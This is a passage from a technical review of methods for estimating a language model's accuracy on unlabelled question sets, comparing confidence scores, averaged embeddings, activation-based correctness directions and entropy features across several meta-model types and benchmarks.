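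The restriction to small base models is probably the most serious of these limitations today. Averaged over the three collections and the three types of meta-model, the error was 5.1 points for OPT-13B, 5.3 for OPT-6.7B, 6.5 for LLaMA-7B and 8.4 for LLaMA-13B. The estimates were worst for the most capable model. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and on MMLU the best meta-model did slightly better for LLaMA-13B than for LLaMA-7B. But the estimates for the OPT models were accurate partly because those models scored close to chance, which would not be true of a model that can answer most of the questions.

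## Do confidence scores or embeddings predict accuracy better, and where does cross-entropy come in?

Confidence scores predict accuracy better than embeddings. Fu and colleagues ran every test in their benchmark with confidence vectors, embedding vectors and the two combined, and confidence vectors alone usually gave the smallest error. They did not test cross-entropy as a separate signal, although their confidence score for open-ended questions, the negative log-likelihood (NLL), is a form of it. In their results, "ce" stands for "confidence plus embedding", not cross-entropy.

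### Building the embedding and combined vectors

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, the activations, for every token. Fu and colleagues take the last layer's activations at the last token of the input, $e(x)$, and average them over all the questions in a dataset:

$$\tilde e_D=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}e(x)$$

For a 13-billion-parameter model this average has 5,120 entries, compared with 20 or 100 in a confidence vector. They therefore use principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce it to its positions along the directions in which the datasets vary most. If $u_k$ is the $k$-th of these directions, entry $k$ of the embedding vector is

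$$z_k=u_k^\top(\tilde e_D-\bar e)$$

where $\bar e$ is the mean of the averages to which they fit the PCA.

The combined vector is the confidence vector followed by the embedding vector. Fu and colleagues write this with a plus sign, but the entries are not added together. A confidence vector with 20 entries and an embedding vector with 10 would give a combined vector with 30.

### What the comparison found

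With three types of regressor in each of the twelve settings, there are 36 comparisons. These are the average errors in percentage points:

| Datasets | Confidence | Embedding | Combined | Confidence alone had the lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 5.4 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 9 of 12 |
| Multiple choice | 6.5 | 9.4 | 8.3 | 10 of 12 |
| Closed-book | 7.1 | 10.5 | 9.3 | 11 of 12 |
| All | 6.3 | 9.0 | 7.9 | 30 of 36 |

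Fu and colleagues give different figures in their text: average errors of 6.27 points for confidence, 8.34 for embeddings and 7.36 for combined vectors, with confidence having the lowest error in 26 of the 36 comparisons. In their table, confidence has the lowest error in 30, or 31 counting a tie. The figures in the text may come from the earlier version of the paper, but the ranking is the same in both.

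The clearest exception is LLaMA-7B on MMLU, where XGBoost's error was 4.52 points with embeddings and 5.42 with confidence. Nearest neighbours also did better with embeddings, by 0.6 points. MMLU contains several closely related subjects, such as high-school, college and conceptual physics, so recognising the topic may be enough to estimate accuracy fairly well. But the advantage disappeared with the larger LLaMA-13B. On the same subjects, XGBoost's error was 7.30 points with embeddings and 5.00 with confidence.

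The other exceptions matter less. Embeddings did better in two comparisons for LLaMA-13B on multiple choice, where every meta-model was off by about 11 points or more, and in one for OPT-6.7B on closed-book questions.

Embeddings contain some information about accuracy. On the multiple-choice collection, XGBoost was off by 7.3 points on average with embeddings, compared with 10.9 for always guessing the average accuracy. Part of this improvement may come from the number of answer options, which alone predicts much of the OPT models' accuracy. Embeddings hardly helped on closed-book questions, which have no options to count. There, XGBoost was off by 10.8 points with embeddings and 8.0 with confidence vectors, while guessing the average was off by 11.0. These closed-book figures leave out OPT-13B, whose baseline figure is probably a mistake.

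### What the average leaves out

The model computes its next-token probabilities from the last layer's activations, so if an answer is a single token that comes straight after the prompt, those activations determine the confidence score exactly. Embeddings do worse because averaging the activations before computing the confidence loses this information.

Suppose a dataset has two options per question, and $z$ is the model's logit for option A minus its logit for option B. The confidence in the chosen option is

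$$s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-|z|}}$$

In one dataset of four questions, $z$ is 4, −4, 4 and −4, and the model is 98% confident each time, twice in A and twice in B. In another, $z$ is 0.2, −0.2, 0.2 and −0.2, and the model is only 55% confident each time. The average of $z$ is zero in both. Apart from a possible normalisation step, $z$ is a weighted sum of the activations, so the averaged activations give the same value of $z$ for both datasets. A confidence vector avoids this problem because it includes a separate score for each question.

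Averaging the embeddings preserves what the questions have in common. If all 1,000 of the hospital's questions are about medicine and have the same layout, the average will reflect both, but it may not reflect how hard the questions are for the model. A set of basic pharmacy questions and a set written for specialists could have similar average embeddings, even if the model's accuracy on them is very different.

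Averaging doesn't destroy every signal, however. If the activations contain a direction $w$ along which right answers score higher than wrong ones, the average score along it is

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}w^\top e(x)=w^\top\tilde e_D$$

so the averaged embedding still contains it. The difficulty is finding $w$ from a small number of datasets.

### Too many directions and too few datasets

Fu and colleagues train each meta-model on about 46 datasets for MMLU, 17 for multiple choice and 10 or 11 for closed-book questions. In a 5,120-dimensional embedding space, many directions would fit the accuracies of 46 datasets perfectly, but most of them would predict poorly on a new dataset. Adding more prompts doesn't help much with this problem.

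The results fit this explanation. The average penalty for using embeddings instead of confidence grew as the number of datasets fell, from 1.7 points on MMLU to 2.9 on multiple choice and 3.3 on closed-book questions. This is only weak evidence, because the collections differ in other ways too.

PCA reduces the number of directions but chooses them without using accuracy. Subject and format probably account for much of the variation between datasets, so PCA will tend to keep the directions that reflect them and could discard a weaker direction related to correctness.

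Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) present evidence in *The Confidence Manifold* that the choice of directions matters. They gave 11 language models questions with right and wrong answers and looked for signs of correctness in the models' activations, using a method that picks directions by how they vary with correctness. Two to eight dimensions worked best, and adding more made the results worse. For GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the AUROC (the chance of scoring a right answer above a wrong one) fell from 0.76 with three dimensions to 0.62 with 32. Features computed without labels reached only 0.51 to 0.62, little better than chance.

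The last layer may also be a poor choice. In the eight models with at least a billion parameters, Cho and colleagues found the strongest signal about 46% to 75% of the way through the layers. The last layer was best only in the three GPT-2 models.

### Why the combined vector doesn't help

Joining the confidence and embedding vectors gave a higher average error than confidence alone on all three collections, even though it should have let the regressor use whichever part was more informative. With nearest neighbours, the combined vector's error was almost the same as that of embeddings alone. The two errors agreed to two decimal places in seven of the twelve settings and differed by 0.02 points in three others.

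Scale is the likely reason. Nearest neighbours compares datasets by their distance, and for a combined vector

$$\text{distance}^2=\lVert\Delta\text{conf}\rVert^2+\lVert\Delta\text{embed}\rVert^2$$

A closed-set confidence score lies between 0 and 1, but an embedding entry can be much larger. On MMLU, each confidence vector has 20 scores between 0.25 and 1, so two vectors can't be more than 3.4 apart, and most are far closer. Fu and colleagues don't mention rescaling the confidence scores or the embeddings.

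We can see the effect by adding invented pairs of embedding entries to the earlier toy example: (12, −5) for nursing, (−4, 3) for history, (10, −3) for nutrition and (3, 7) for law.

| Seen dataset | True accuracy, two prompts | Confidence distance to nursing | Embedding distance | Combined distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 62%, 60% | 0.03, 0.04 | 17.9 | 17.9 |
| Nutrition | 54%, 55% | 0.11, 0.10 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
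| Law | 41%, 40% | 0.42, 0.39 | 15.0 | 15.0 |

With confidence alone, the estimate is 59%, close to the expected 61%. With the combined vector, the confidence scores have practically no influence on which rows are nearest. Two of the nearest rows are from nutrition and one is from law, and the estimate falls to 50%.

This explanation also fits the only two settings where the errors differed by more than 0.02 points. Both were on closed-book questions, and NLLs can contribute more to the distance because they have no upper limit. For LLaMA-7B on these questions, the combined vector lowered the nearest-neighbour error from 10.74 to 9.14 points, although confidence alone had an error of 7.10.

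XGBoost splits on one entry at a time, so the relative scale of the entries doesn't matter. It made better use of the combined vector, with an average error of 6.4 points, compared with 7.6 for embeddings and 5.9 for confidence. But the combined vector was still worse than confidence alone in eight of XGBoost's twelve settings, better in three and tied in one. With so few datasets, extra entries make the trees more likely to fit a coincidental pattern.

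Ha and Vo (2025), in *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, found a similar problem when predicting whether individual answers were correct. They added four or five features based on probability and entropy to 4,096 activations from a middle layer. This usually improved predictions on new datasets but sometimes made them worse. In some of the failures, the regressor gave the added features too little weight compared with the activations. Rescaling the features wouldn't fix that, because they used a random forest, whose decision trees, like XGBoost's, are unaffected by feature scale.

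### A correctness direction learned from single questions

Activations can be more useful when the training examples are single questions instead of whole datasets. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded which questions a language model answered correctly. They took the activations at the end of each question, before the model had generated any of its answer, and calculated the average for questions it got right and for those it got wrong. The difference between these averages gives a correctness direction, and a question's score is its position along it:

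$$w=\mu_{\text{right}}-\mu_{\text{wrong}},\qquad \text{score}(h)=\frac{(h-\mu)^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

Here $h$ is the question's activation vector and $\mu$ is the midpoint between the two averages.

They learned the direction from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and tested it on other datasets without retraining. For comparison, they trained a classifier only on embeddings of the question text from a separate OpenAI model. The table gives the range of AUROCs across six language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

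| Test questions | Correctness direction | Question text only |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, held-out questions | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| GSM8K mathematics problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

For most models, the text-only classifier was slightly better than the correctness direction on the trivia it was trained on, but it was usually worse on other subjects. A question's topic is a useful clue as long as the topics stay the same. Since the correctness direction transferred better, the activations must contain something about what the model knows that isn't in the question's text.

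Neither method worked well on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The correctness direction did work on sums such as 5 plus 2, so numbers alone don't explain the failure. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues turned the scores into right-or-wrong predictions with a threshold from the training data. On GSM8K, the trivia direction's predictions were correct about 50% of the time. Predictions from a direction learned from GSM8K itself were correct 65% to 67% of the time, so the activations do contain some signal. Knowing a fact and solving a problem in several steps seem to produce different patterns in the activations.

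The method also needs few labelled questions. Its performance was already robust with 160, and 2,560 were enough to match the full training set of 48,540. A seen dataset with 1,000 labelled questions is therefore large enough for finding a correctness direction, but Fu and colleagues' embedding method reduces it to one average embedding and one accuracy per prompt.

A whole dataset's correctness scores can shift up or down without changing the AUROC, so the hospital couldn't rely on their average to estimate accuracy. On the city questions, the trivia direction had an AUROC of 0.84 for Ministral 8B, but its predictions using the trivia threshold were correct only 50.0% of the time, compared with 77.4% for a direction and threshold learned from city questions. Presumably almost all the scores fell on the same side of the trivia threshold. Counting the questions above it would then give an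 estimated accuracy near 0% or 100%, as can happen when average thresholded confidence uses a badly placed threshold.

Training on more varied data can make the direction more general. Cho and colleagues found that classifiers trained on one dataset had AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on others, but training on several datasets together raised the range to 0.73–0.91 for instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters. The directions that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues learned from their narrower datasets were mostly at right angles to each other, so they had little in common.

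### Do activations tell you more than confidence?

Even a good correctness direction may add little to ordinary confidence scores. Cho and colleagues found that activations and output-based measures worked about equally well on standard question answering. Activations were much better on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, because a model can be very confident in a popular myth, which makes its token probabilities misleading.

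The result was similar in *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), which compared predictors of how sensitive a model is to shortcuts in physics problems. A classifier trained on activations had an AUROC 0.033 higher than one based on entropy (95% interval for the difference: −0.074 to 0.141). The test covered only 135 problem families, so it could have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

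Activations could therefore be most valuable on the hospital's questions about outdated guidelines, where confidence fails, but nobody has shown that they help there. The averaged embeddings in Fu and colleagues' benchmark are a poor test of this. For a dataset-level estimate, the hospital should start with confidence scores, which also don't require storing activations.

### Cross-entropy, NLL, perplexity and entropy

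Cross-entropy measures how well a model's probabilities $p$ match a target distribution $q$ over the next token:

$$H(q,p)=-\sum_w q(w)\log p(w)$$

Cross-entropy depends on the target distribution $q$ you choose. If $q$ gives all its weight to the correct token, the cross-entropy is minus the log probability of that token, which is what the term usually means in language model training. Calculating it requires the correct answer, so you could do it for the seen datasets but not for the hospital's unlabelled questions. It therefore can't be an input to the meta-model.

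Cross-entropy requires no answer key if $q$ puts all its weight on the token the model wrote. Summing it over the whole answer gives the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which Fu and colleagues already use for open-ended questions. Perplexity, which is the NLL adjusted for length, did worse in their tests.

Entropy is what you get when $q$ is the model's own distribution $p$:

$$H(p)=-\sum_w p(w)\log p(w)$$

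It depends on all the tokens the model might have written, including those it didn't choose.

Suppose a nursing question asks when Florence Nightingale was born. The correct answer is 12 May 1820, and the model writes "12 May 1810". For simplicity, we treat each part of the date as one token and ignore all other tokens.

| Model's probabilities | Token written | Correct token | NLL of written token | Cross-entropy against correct token | Entropy |
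|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "12" 0.90, "15" 0.10 | 12 | 12 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| "May" 0.80, "June" 0.20 | May | May | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| "1810" 0.50, "1820" 0.30, "1830" 0.20 | 1810 | 1820 | 0.69 | 1.20 | 1.03 |
| Sum | | | 1.02 | 1.53 | 1.86 |

The perplexity is $e^{1.02/3}$, or about 1.41. If the correct year were 1810, the cross-entropy against the correct answer would fall to 1.02, the same as the NLL. The NLL, perplexity and entropy would not change, because none of them depends on the answer key.

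Entropy can also change while NLL stays the same. Suppose the model still gives "1810" a probability of 0.50 but spreads the rest evenly over 50 other years. The NLL of that token is still 0.69, but the entropy rises from 1.03 to 2.65. Entropy therefore distinguishes cases where the remaining probability is on a few plausible years from cases where it is spread over many. Fu and colleagues didn't test whether this helps to estimate accuracy, but Memoli Buffa and Del Corro base their estimator on token entropies.

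For closed-set questions, cross-entropy against the model's own choice would give the regressor essentially the same information as the existing confidence score. When the probabilities are restricted to the listed options, this cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the confidence score, so Jupiter's score of 0.625 becomes 0.47. Higher confidence always gives a lower value, so the sorted scores come out in reverse order.

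## Which type of meta-model works best?

No type of regressor works best everywhere. With confidence vectors as input, boosted decision trees (XGBoost) and nearest-neighbour regression were practically tied in Fu and colleagues' benchmark, followed by a small neural network and then linear models. Hu and colleagues recommend linear regression, but in their main test it did well only when its input was a few numbers per set of questions instead of a whole confidence vector, and that test barely distinguishes good estimators from guessing.

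### How each regressor produces an estimate

Nearest-neighbour regression stores the training rows and averages the accuracies of the $k$ rows closest to the target vector $v$:

$$\widehat{\text{acc}}=\frac1k\sum_{j\in N_k(v)}\text{acc}_j$$

Fu and colleagues used Euclidean distance and three neighbours, which may all come from the same dataset under different prompts. Averaging each dataset's rows into one would guarantee neighbours from three different datasets, but they don't report trying this.

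Linear regression gives each entry of the vector a fixed weight:

$$\widehat{\text{acc}}=b+\sum_{i=1}^{d}w_iv_i$$

The weights are those that minimise the squared error on the training rows.

The neural network computes 1,536 weighted sums of the entries, sets the negative ones to zero, and takes a weighted sum of the results:

$$\widehat{\text{acc}}=b_2+w_2^\top\max(0,\,W_1v+b_1)$$

It has about 34,000 weights for a vector with 20 entries and about 157,000 for one with 100. Fu and colleagues trained it to minimise squared error, using the Adam optimiser and a learning rate of 0.00001. At each training step they switched off a random 20% of the hidden units (dropout), which discourages the network from relying on any one of them. They stopped training after 50 passes through the data, or earlier if the error on held-out rows had not improved for seven passes.

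XGBoost adds up many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the trees before it:

$$\widehat{\text{acc}}=a_0+\eta\sum_{m=1}^{M}h_m(v)$$

Here $a_0$ is a starting value, $h_m$ is the $m$-th tree and $\eta$ is the learning rate. For the six toy rows for history, nutrition and law, $a_0$ is their average accuracy, 52%, and we use $\eta=0.5$. The first tree might split on the middle entry of the vector. The two law rows fall on the low side, and their accuracy averages 11.5 points below 52%, while the other four rows average 5.75 points above it. The nursing questions fall on the high side, so their estimate rises by half of 5.75 points, to 54.9%. The second tree separates history from the rest, and nursing again falls on history's side, so its estimate rises to 57.9%.

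Fu and colleagues tested XGBoost with 100 to 1,000 trees, each three to nine splits deep. They tried 300 random combinations of settings and chose among them by five-fold cross-validation, which means fitting 1,500 models for each training set.

The regressors also behave differently when a target is unlike anything in the training data. A nearest-neighbour estimate cannot be lower than the lowest accuracy among the seen datasets, and tree estimates level off in much the same way. Linear regression and neural networks extend the trend beyond the training data. This could help if the hospital's questions are harder than every seen dataset, but it can also produce an accuracy estimate below zero.

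### XGBoost and nearest neighbours are practically tied

These are the average errors on confidence vectors in Fu and colleagues' benchmark, in percentage points:

| Datasets | XGBoost | Three nearest neighbours | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.7 | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| Multiple choice | 5.5 | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| Closed-book | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| All twelve settings | 5.88 | 5.94 | 7.18 |

XGBoost had the lowest error in seven settings, all on MMLU or multiple choice. On closed-book questions it never had the lowest error, and its average error was the highest of the three types of meta-model. The closed-book meta-models learned from only ten or eleven datasets, which a flexible set of trees can easily memorise.

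The overall gap between XGBoost and nearest neighbours is 0.06 points. Repeating one experiment changed an error by more than a point, so the gap is too small to favour either method. Nearest neighbours is more practical because it needs no training and shows the hospital which datasets its estimate came from.

The choice matters more with embedding vectors, where the neural network was off by 11.7 points on average and the other two by 7.6 each. On MMLU, it did no better for any of the four language models than always guessing the average accuracy, and for the OPT models its error was more than twice that of this baseline. Neural networks are sensitive to the scale of their inputs, so the lack of rescaling may explain the poor results here too.

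Fu and colleagues left linear models out of their tables because they "perform much worse". They give no figures.

### A second comparison, with features that measure uncertainty

Hu and colleagues' benchmark, AEBench, covers one language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, prompted without solved examples. In seven of the ten datasets, the model chooses from fixed options: CosmosQA, HellaSwag, MMLU, two sets of sentiment questions (IMDB and Amazon reviews), and two sets from HaluEval in which the model judges whether a dialogue or a summary contains invented content. The other three, SQuAD v2 and two versions of TriviaQA, have free-text answers. Each dataset has 10,000 questions. Accuracy ranged from 60.7% on the HaluEval summaries to 85.7% on CosmosQA, and recall reached 94.4% on SQuAD.

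AEBench compares twelve methods. Five estimate accuracy directly: the average accuracy on the training data, mean confidence, temperature scaling, average thresholded confidence (ATC), and the share of answers with a confidence above 0.8. The other seven are features for a meta-model. Three are the confidence vector, the number of answers above a confidence threshold, and the difference in word frequencies between the training data and the unlabelled questions. The remaining four measure uncertainty from the probabilities $p_k$ of the answer options.

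The table applies the uncertainty features to the planet question, where the options' probabilities after normalisation are 0.625, 0.1875, 0.125 and 0.0625.

| Feature | Formula | Planet question | If the model were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | highest $p_k$ minus second highest | 0.44 | 1 |
| Entropy | $-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$ | 1.04 | 0 |
| DeepGini | $\sum_k p_k^2$ | 0.45 | 1 |
| Energy score, with $\tau=1$ | $-\tau\log\sum_k e^{p_k/\tau}$ | −1.66 | −1.74 |

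Hu and colleagues correlate each feature with accuracy, so they appear to average it into one number per set of questions. The energy score comes from work on image classifiers. *Energy-based Automated Model Evaluation* (2024) used a score of this kind to predict accuracy, and found that replacing ordinary linear regression with outlier-resistant versions made no significant difference.

The four features overlap heavily. On a question with two options, all of them depend only on the probability of the chosen one. DeepGini and the energy score are nearly interchangeable even with more options, because the probabilities sum to 1 and so, for $K$ options,

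$$\sum_k e^{p_k/\tau}\approx K+\frac1\tau+\frac{1}{2\tau^2}\sum_kp_k^2$$

The last term is DeepGini times a constant, and it is the only term on the right-hand side that depends on the probabilities. In linear regression, the two features gave errors within 0.01 points of each other on all seven datasets with fixed options.

### The main results of AEBench

In the main experiment, the training and test data came from the same dataset. The average errors over the ten datasets were as follows, in percentage points:

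| Feature | Linear regression | Nearest neighbours | XGBoost | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence vector | 3.88 | 3.41 | 3.55 | 9.70 |
| Answers above 0.8 | 3.40 | 3.65 | 3.48 | 70.83 |
| Word frequencies | 3.57 | 4.42 | 3.49 | 70.69 |
| Margin | 3.41 | 3.54 | 3.41 | 70.33 |
| Entropy | 3.40 | 3.74 | 3.51 | 70.74 |
| DeepGini | 3.40 | 3.82 | 3.49 | 77.93 |
| Energy score | 3.41 | 3.94 | 3.47 | 70.57 |

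Guessing the average accuracy of the training data had an error of 3.50 points. ATC was off by 4.38 points, temperature scaling by 19.21, the fixed threshold of 0.8 by 25.76 and mean confidence by 28.66.

The free-text datasets inflate the last three figures. On the seven datasets with fixed options, mean confidence was off by 19.7 points, and temperature scaling cut this to 6.3. On the free-text datasets, mean confidence was off by 38 to 68 points. Overconfidence, which Hu and colleagues give as the reason for mean confidence's errors, can't explain the errors on free text. Recall on SQuAD was 94.4%, so an overestimate could be at most 5.6 points, but the reported error is 67.7. The average estimate must therefore have been about 27%, which is far too low. The same calculation gives 27% to 28% for both versions of TriviaQA. The likely cause, as suggested earlier, is the use of rescaled negative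 log-likelihoods as confidence.

### Does a gain of 0.1 points mean anything?

Linear regression on entropy beat the training average by 0.1 points, and the best combination of features, with an error of 3.36, beat it by 0.14. Hu and colleagues conclude that uncertainty features work best.

All of the gain comes from CosmosQA, where entropy cut the error from 3.39 to 2.34 points. Over the other nine datasets, the average error was 3.52 points for entropy and 3.51 for the training average.

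Sampling error is another reason no method could have gained much. A meta-model needs many training rows, so Hu and colleagues must have divided each dataset into subsets and used each subset as a row. If the subsets are random, those from the same dataset all have the same underlying accuracy, and their measured accuracies differ only by chance. Even an estimator that predicted the underlying accuracy exactly would miss each subset's score by the sampling error.

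Hu and colleagues don't state how many questions a subset contains, but the sampling-error formula gives an estimate. With 100 questions per subset, it predicts an average error of 3.48 points over the ten datasets, almost exactly the 3.50 they report for the training average. It predicts 4.9 with 50 questions and 2.5 with 200. The match at 100 is partly built in, since that size was chosen to fit the average. But the formula also predicts that the error on SQuAD should be about half as large as elsewhere, because nearly every answer there was right. The reported error on SQuAD is by far the smallest, at 1.38 points against a predicted 1.83. Most of the error in this experiment is therefore probably sampling noise.

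A feature can reduce this noise only by showing which subsets happened to contain easier questions. If the entropy of a single answer has a correlation of $r$ with whether that answer is right, the averages over a random subset have the same correlation, so linear regression can at best multiply the error by $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. A reduction in error from 3.50 to 3.40 points corresponds to $r\approx0.24$. The experiment therefore measures how well entropy separates right answers from wrong ones within a dataset, but the hospital needs to know whether its questions are harder for the model than those in other datasets.

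Searching for the best combination of features helps little. Hu and colleagues used linear regression to test all 120 combinations of two or more of the seven features. The best combination was margin, entropy and the energy score, and its error was 0.04 points lower than that of entropy alone. Choosing the lowest of 120 test errors would probably produce an advantage of that size by chance. The worst combination, the confidence vector with the number of answers above a threshold, had an error of 4.62 points.

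XGBoost often learned nothing in this experiment. On the Wikipedia version of TriviaQA, its error was 3.67 points with each of the seven features, the same as the error from always predicting the training average. It presumably found no split worth making and gave every subset the same estimate, which is nearly correct for random subsets of one dataset.

### Why the neural network was off by 70 points

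Hu and colleagues conclude from the neural network's errors that such a simple network has trouble learning the relation between features and accuracy. The size of the errors points to a training failure instead. With the number of answers above 0.8 as the feature, they compare with the language model's accuracies like this:

| Dataset | Language model's accuracy | Network's error |
|---|---|---|
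| CosmosQA | 85.7% | 86.1 points |
| HellaSwag | 74.2% | 75.0 |
| MMLU | 61.3% | 60.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 62.1% | 60.6 |
| SQuAD | 94.4% | 94.2 |
| Average of all ten datasets | 70.6% | 70.8 |

The table shows errors equal to the true accuracy, which is what an estimator that always outputs zero would produce. The network had not even learned to output the average accuracy in its training data, which would have reduced the error to about 3.5 points and requires no relation between features and accuracy. With DeepGini, the error on one version of TriviaQA was 101.7 points, which is impossible for any estimate between 0% and 100%.

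The cause isn't known. Hu and colleagues took their settings from earlier work, and Fu and colleagues' very low learning rate may be too low for a network with one input and far fewer training rows. The same network worked acceptably with confidence vectors on the seven datasets with fixed options, where it was off by 3.9 points. These results therefore aren't evidence against neural networks as meta-models. Fu and colleagues' benchmark is better evidence, because the network trained properly there and still came last on average.

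The failed runs also suggest that there were few test subsets, perhaps ten or fewer per dataset. If the network's estimates were zero, its errors equal the average accuracy of the test subsets. For the HaluEval dialogues, that average would be 68.9%, while the accuracy on all 10,000 questions was 65.3%. A gap this large would be very unlikely with dozens of test subsets of 100 questions each. Having so few subsets would make differences of 0.1 points even harder to interpret.

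### Why the two studies disagree about linear regression

Linear regression was the worst meta-model in Fu and colleagues' tests and the best in Hu and colleagues', but the results agree when you compare the same features. Linear regression also did badly in AEBench when given confidence vectors. Its error of 3.88 points was higher than that of nearest neighbours (3.41) and even that of predicting the training average. It did well only when its input was just a few numbers, such as entropy alone or the best combination of three uncertainty features.

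The number of weights explains this. A regression fits one weight per feature plus a constant, so it fits two numbers for one feature, four for three features and 101 for a confidence vector of 100 entries. Fu and colleagues had at most about 17 training datasets for vectors of that length. Neighbouring percentiles are also almost equal, so the regression can give one a large positive weight and the next a large negative weight with little effect on the training datasets. If the gap between those percentiles is slightly different on a new dataset, the estimate can be far off.

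This problem is severe in the toy example, which has six rows and five vector entries, so a linear regression with a constant fits all six accuracies exactly. The last column shows how the pharmacy estimate changes if the accuracy for the second history prompt is 61% instead of 60%.

| Method | Nursing | Pharmacy | Pharmacy after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy | 61% | 54% | 54% |
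| Three nearest neighbours | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| Linear regression on all five entries | 59% | 39% | 90% |
| Linear regression on the average of the entries | 60% | 61% | 62% |

When the regression uses all five entries, changing one training row by one point moves the pharmacy estimate by 51 points. This regression does well on nursing, which closely resembles the history rows, so the hospital might not notice the problem until it tried an unusual set of questions. Averaging the entries first makes the estimate stable. However, the average doesn't show pharmacy's split between near-certainty and guessing, and the resulting estimate is 7 points too high.

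Penalising large weights, as ridge regression does, is a standard remedy that keeps the whole vector. Fu and colleagues don't say which linear models they tried, so it's unclear whether any had such a penalty. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro also compared types of model, including logistic regression and random forests, but they were predicting whether single answers are correct.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

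In a test closer to the hospital's situation, Hu and colleagues also trained each method on one dataset and tested it on another, for all 42 pairs of datasets with fixed options and all six pairs with free text. They report only the method with the lowest error for each pair, so these figures are better than anyone could expect without knowing the answers.

| Trained on | Tested on | Difference in accuracy | Lowest error | Method |
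|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosmosQA | HaluEval summaries | 25.0 points | 24.9 points | XGBoost, word frequencies |
| SQuAD | TriviaQA (Wikipedia) | 28.8 | 26.2 | Linear regression, entropy |
| CosmosQA | Amazon reviews | 23.6 | 14.6 | Linear regression, margin |
| CosmosQA | MMLU | 24.4 | 3.7 | ATC |
| MMLU | CosmosQA | 24.4 | 3.0 | ATC |
| IMDB reviews | Amazon reviews | 3.6 | 3.6 | Linear regression, word frequencies |

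The largest error, 26.2, was for SQuAD and TriviaQA. Hu and colleagues describe it as an increase of 746%, but it is 7.46 times 3.51, linear regression's lowest error when trained and tested on that version of TriviaQA, so the increase is 646%. The best method did little better on this pair than assuming that recall on TriviaQA would be the same as on SQuAD.

XGBoost's trees can't continue a trend beyond their training data, which explains its error when trained on CosmosQA and tested on the HaluEval summaries. Random subsets of CosmosQA have accuracies around 86%, so there are hardly any training examples below 75% and the trees can't produce an estimate near the summaries' 61%. The error is almost exactly the difference between the two datasets' accuracies. Linear regression can predict lower accuracies than those in its training data, which may be why it was the best method for 20 of the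 48 pairs, compared with eight for ATC. It also had more chances to be the best, because Hu and colleagues tried it with at least seven features, while ATC has only one version.

Transfer worked very well among CosmosQA, HellaSwag and MMLU, which all have four options per question. The lowest error averaged 4.0 points over the six pairs, close to the sampling noise, even though the datasets' accuracies differ by 16 points on average. When the training data had four options and the test data had two, the lowest error averaged 9.0 points, although the accuracies differed by less (12 points). There are too few datasets to be sure, but the format of the questions seems to matter more than their subject, which fits the earlier finding that the number of options explains much of what a meta-model learns.

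Training on a different dataset occasionally appeared to lower the error. For the HaluEval dialogues, the best error was 4.54 points with training data from the same dataset and 3.35 with training data from MMLU. Hu and colleagues suggest that the two tasks have something in common. But sampling noise alone should produce an error of about 3.8 points on subsets of 100 dialogue questions, so the 4.54-point error probably reflects an unlucky choice of test subsets.

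Training on a single dataset is an extreme case, since Fu and colleagues trained on at least ten. Still, the differences between pairs of datasets, from 3 to 26 points, are far larger than those between regressors in either study. Before comparing regressors, the hospital should collect seen datasets in the same format as its own questions. These should include some on which the model's accuracy is lower, and some on which it is higher, than the hospital expects on its own questions.

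## Does it help to predict each answer's correctness first and then average?

Predicting whether each answer is correct, then averaging the predictions, makes every answer a training example. This gives a meta-model thousands of examples to learn from, whereas Fu and colleagues' meta-models had a few dozen datasets at most. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro ran the main test of this design. Their accuracy estimates were off by 3 to 15 percentage points after training on one easy and one hard benchmark, but typically by 20 or more after training on a single benchmark. The choice of training benchmarks mattered much more than the type of classifier, and a threshold on one score usually did better than a classifier.

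### Two ways to use the same labels

Fu and colleagues reduce each dataset to one vector and fit a regression from vectors to accuracies. The alternative is to train a classifier on single answers. Its input is a set of statistics about one answer $x$, and its output $\hat P(x)$ is the probability that the answer is right. The estimate for a target with $m$ answers is the average of these probabilities:

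$$\widehat{\text{acc}}=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\hat P(x_i)$$

Ten labelled datasets of 1,000 questions each provide 10,000 training rows for the classifier but only ten for the regression, plus near-copies of those ten if there are several prompts.

Like mean confidence, the average predicted probability of correctness matches the model's accuracy on the target data, apart from sampling noise, if the probabilities are calibrated on that data or if their errors cancel. Calibration on the training data doesn't guarantee either.

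Average thresholded confidence (ATC) is the simplest version of this design. Its "classifier" gives a probability of 1 to every answer whose score passes the threshold and 0 to the rest.

### Seventeen numbers per answer

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro call their method Entropy Sentinel. At each token of an answer, it computes the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, using only the 20 most likely tokens:

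$$\tilde H_t=-\sum_{i\in\text{top }20}p_{t,i}\log p_{t,i}$$

Leaving out the rest of the vocabulary made little difference. For Phi-3.5-mini, using the full vocabulary changed most of the statistics' AUROC for separating right from wrong answers by less than 0.01.

An answer may have hundreds of these entropies, so the method condenses them into an entropy profile of 17 numbers. Suppose an answer has five tokens with entropies of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 1.3 and 0.3, and the model assigned those tokens probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.98, 0.40 and 0.90.

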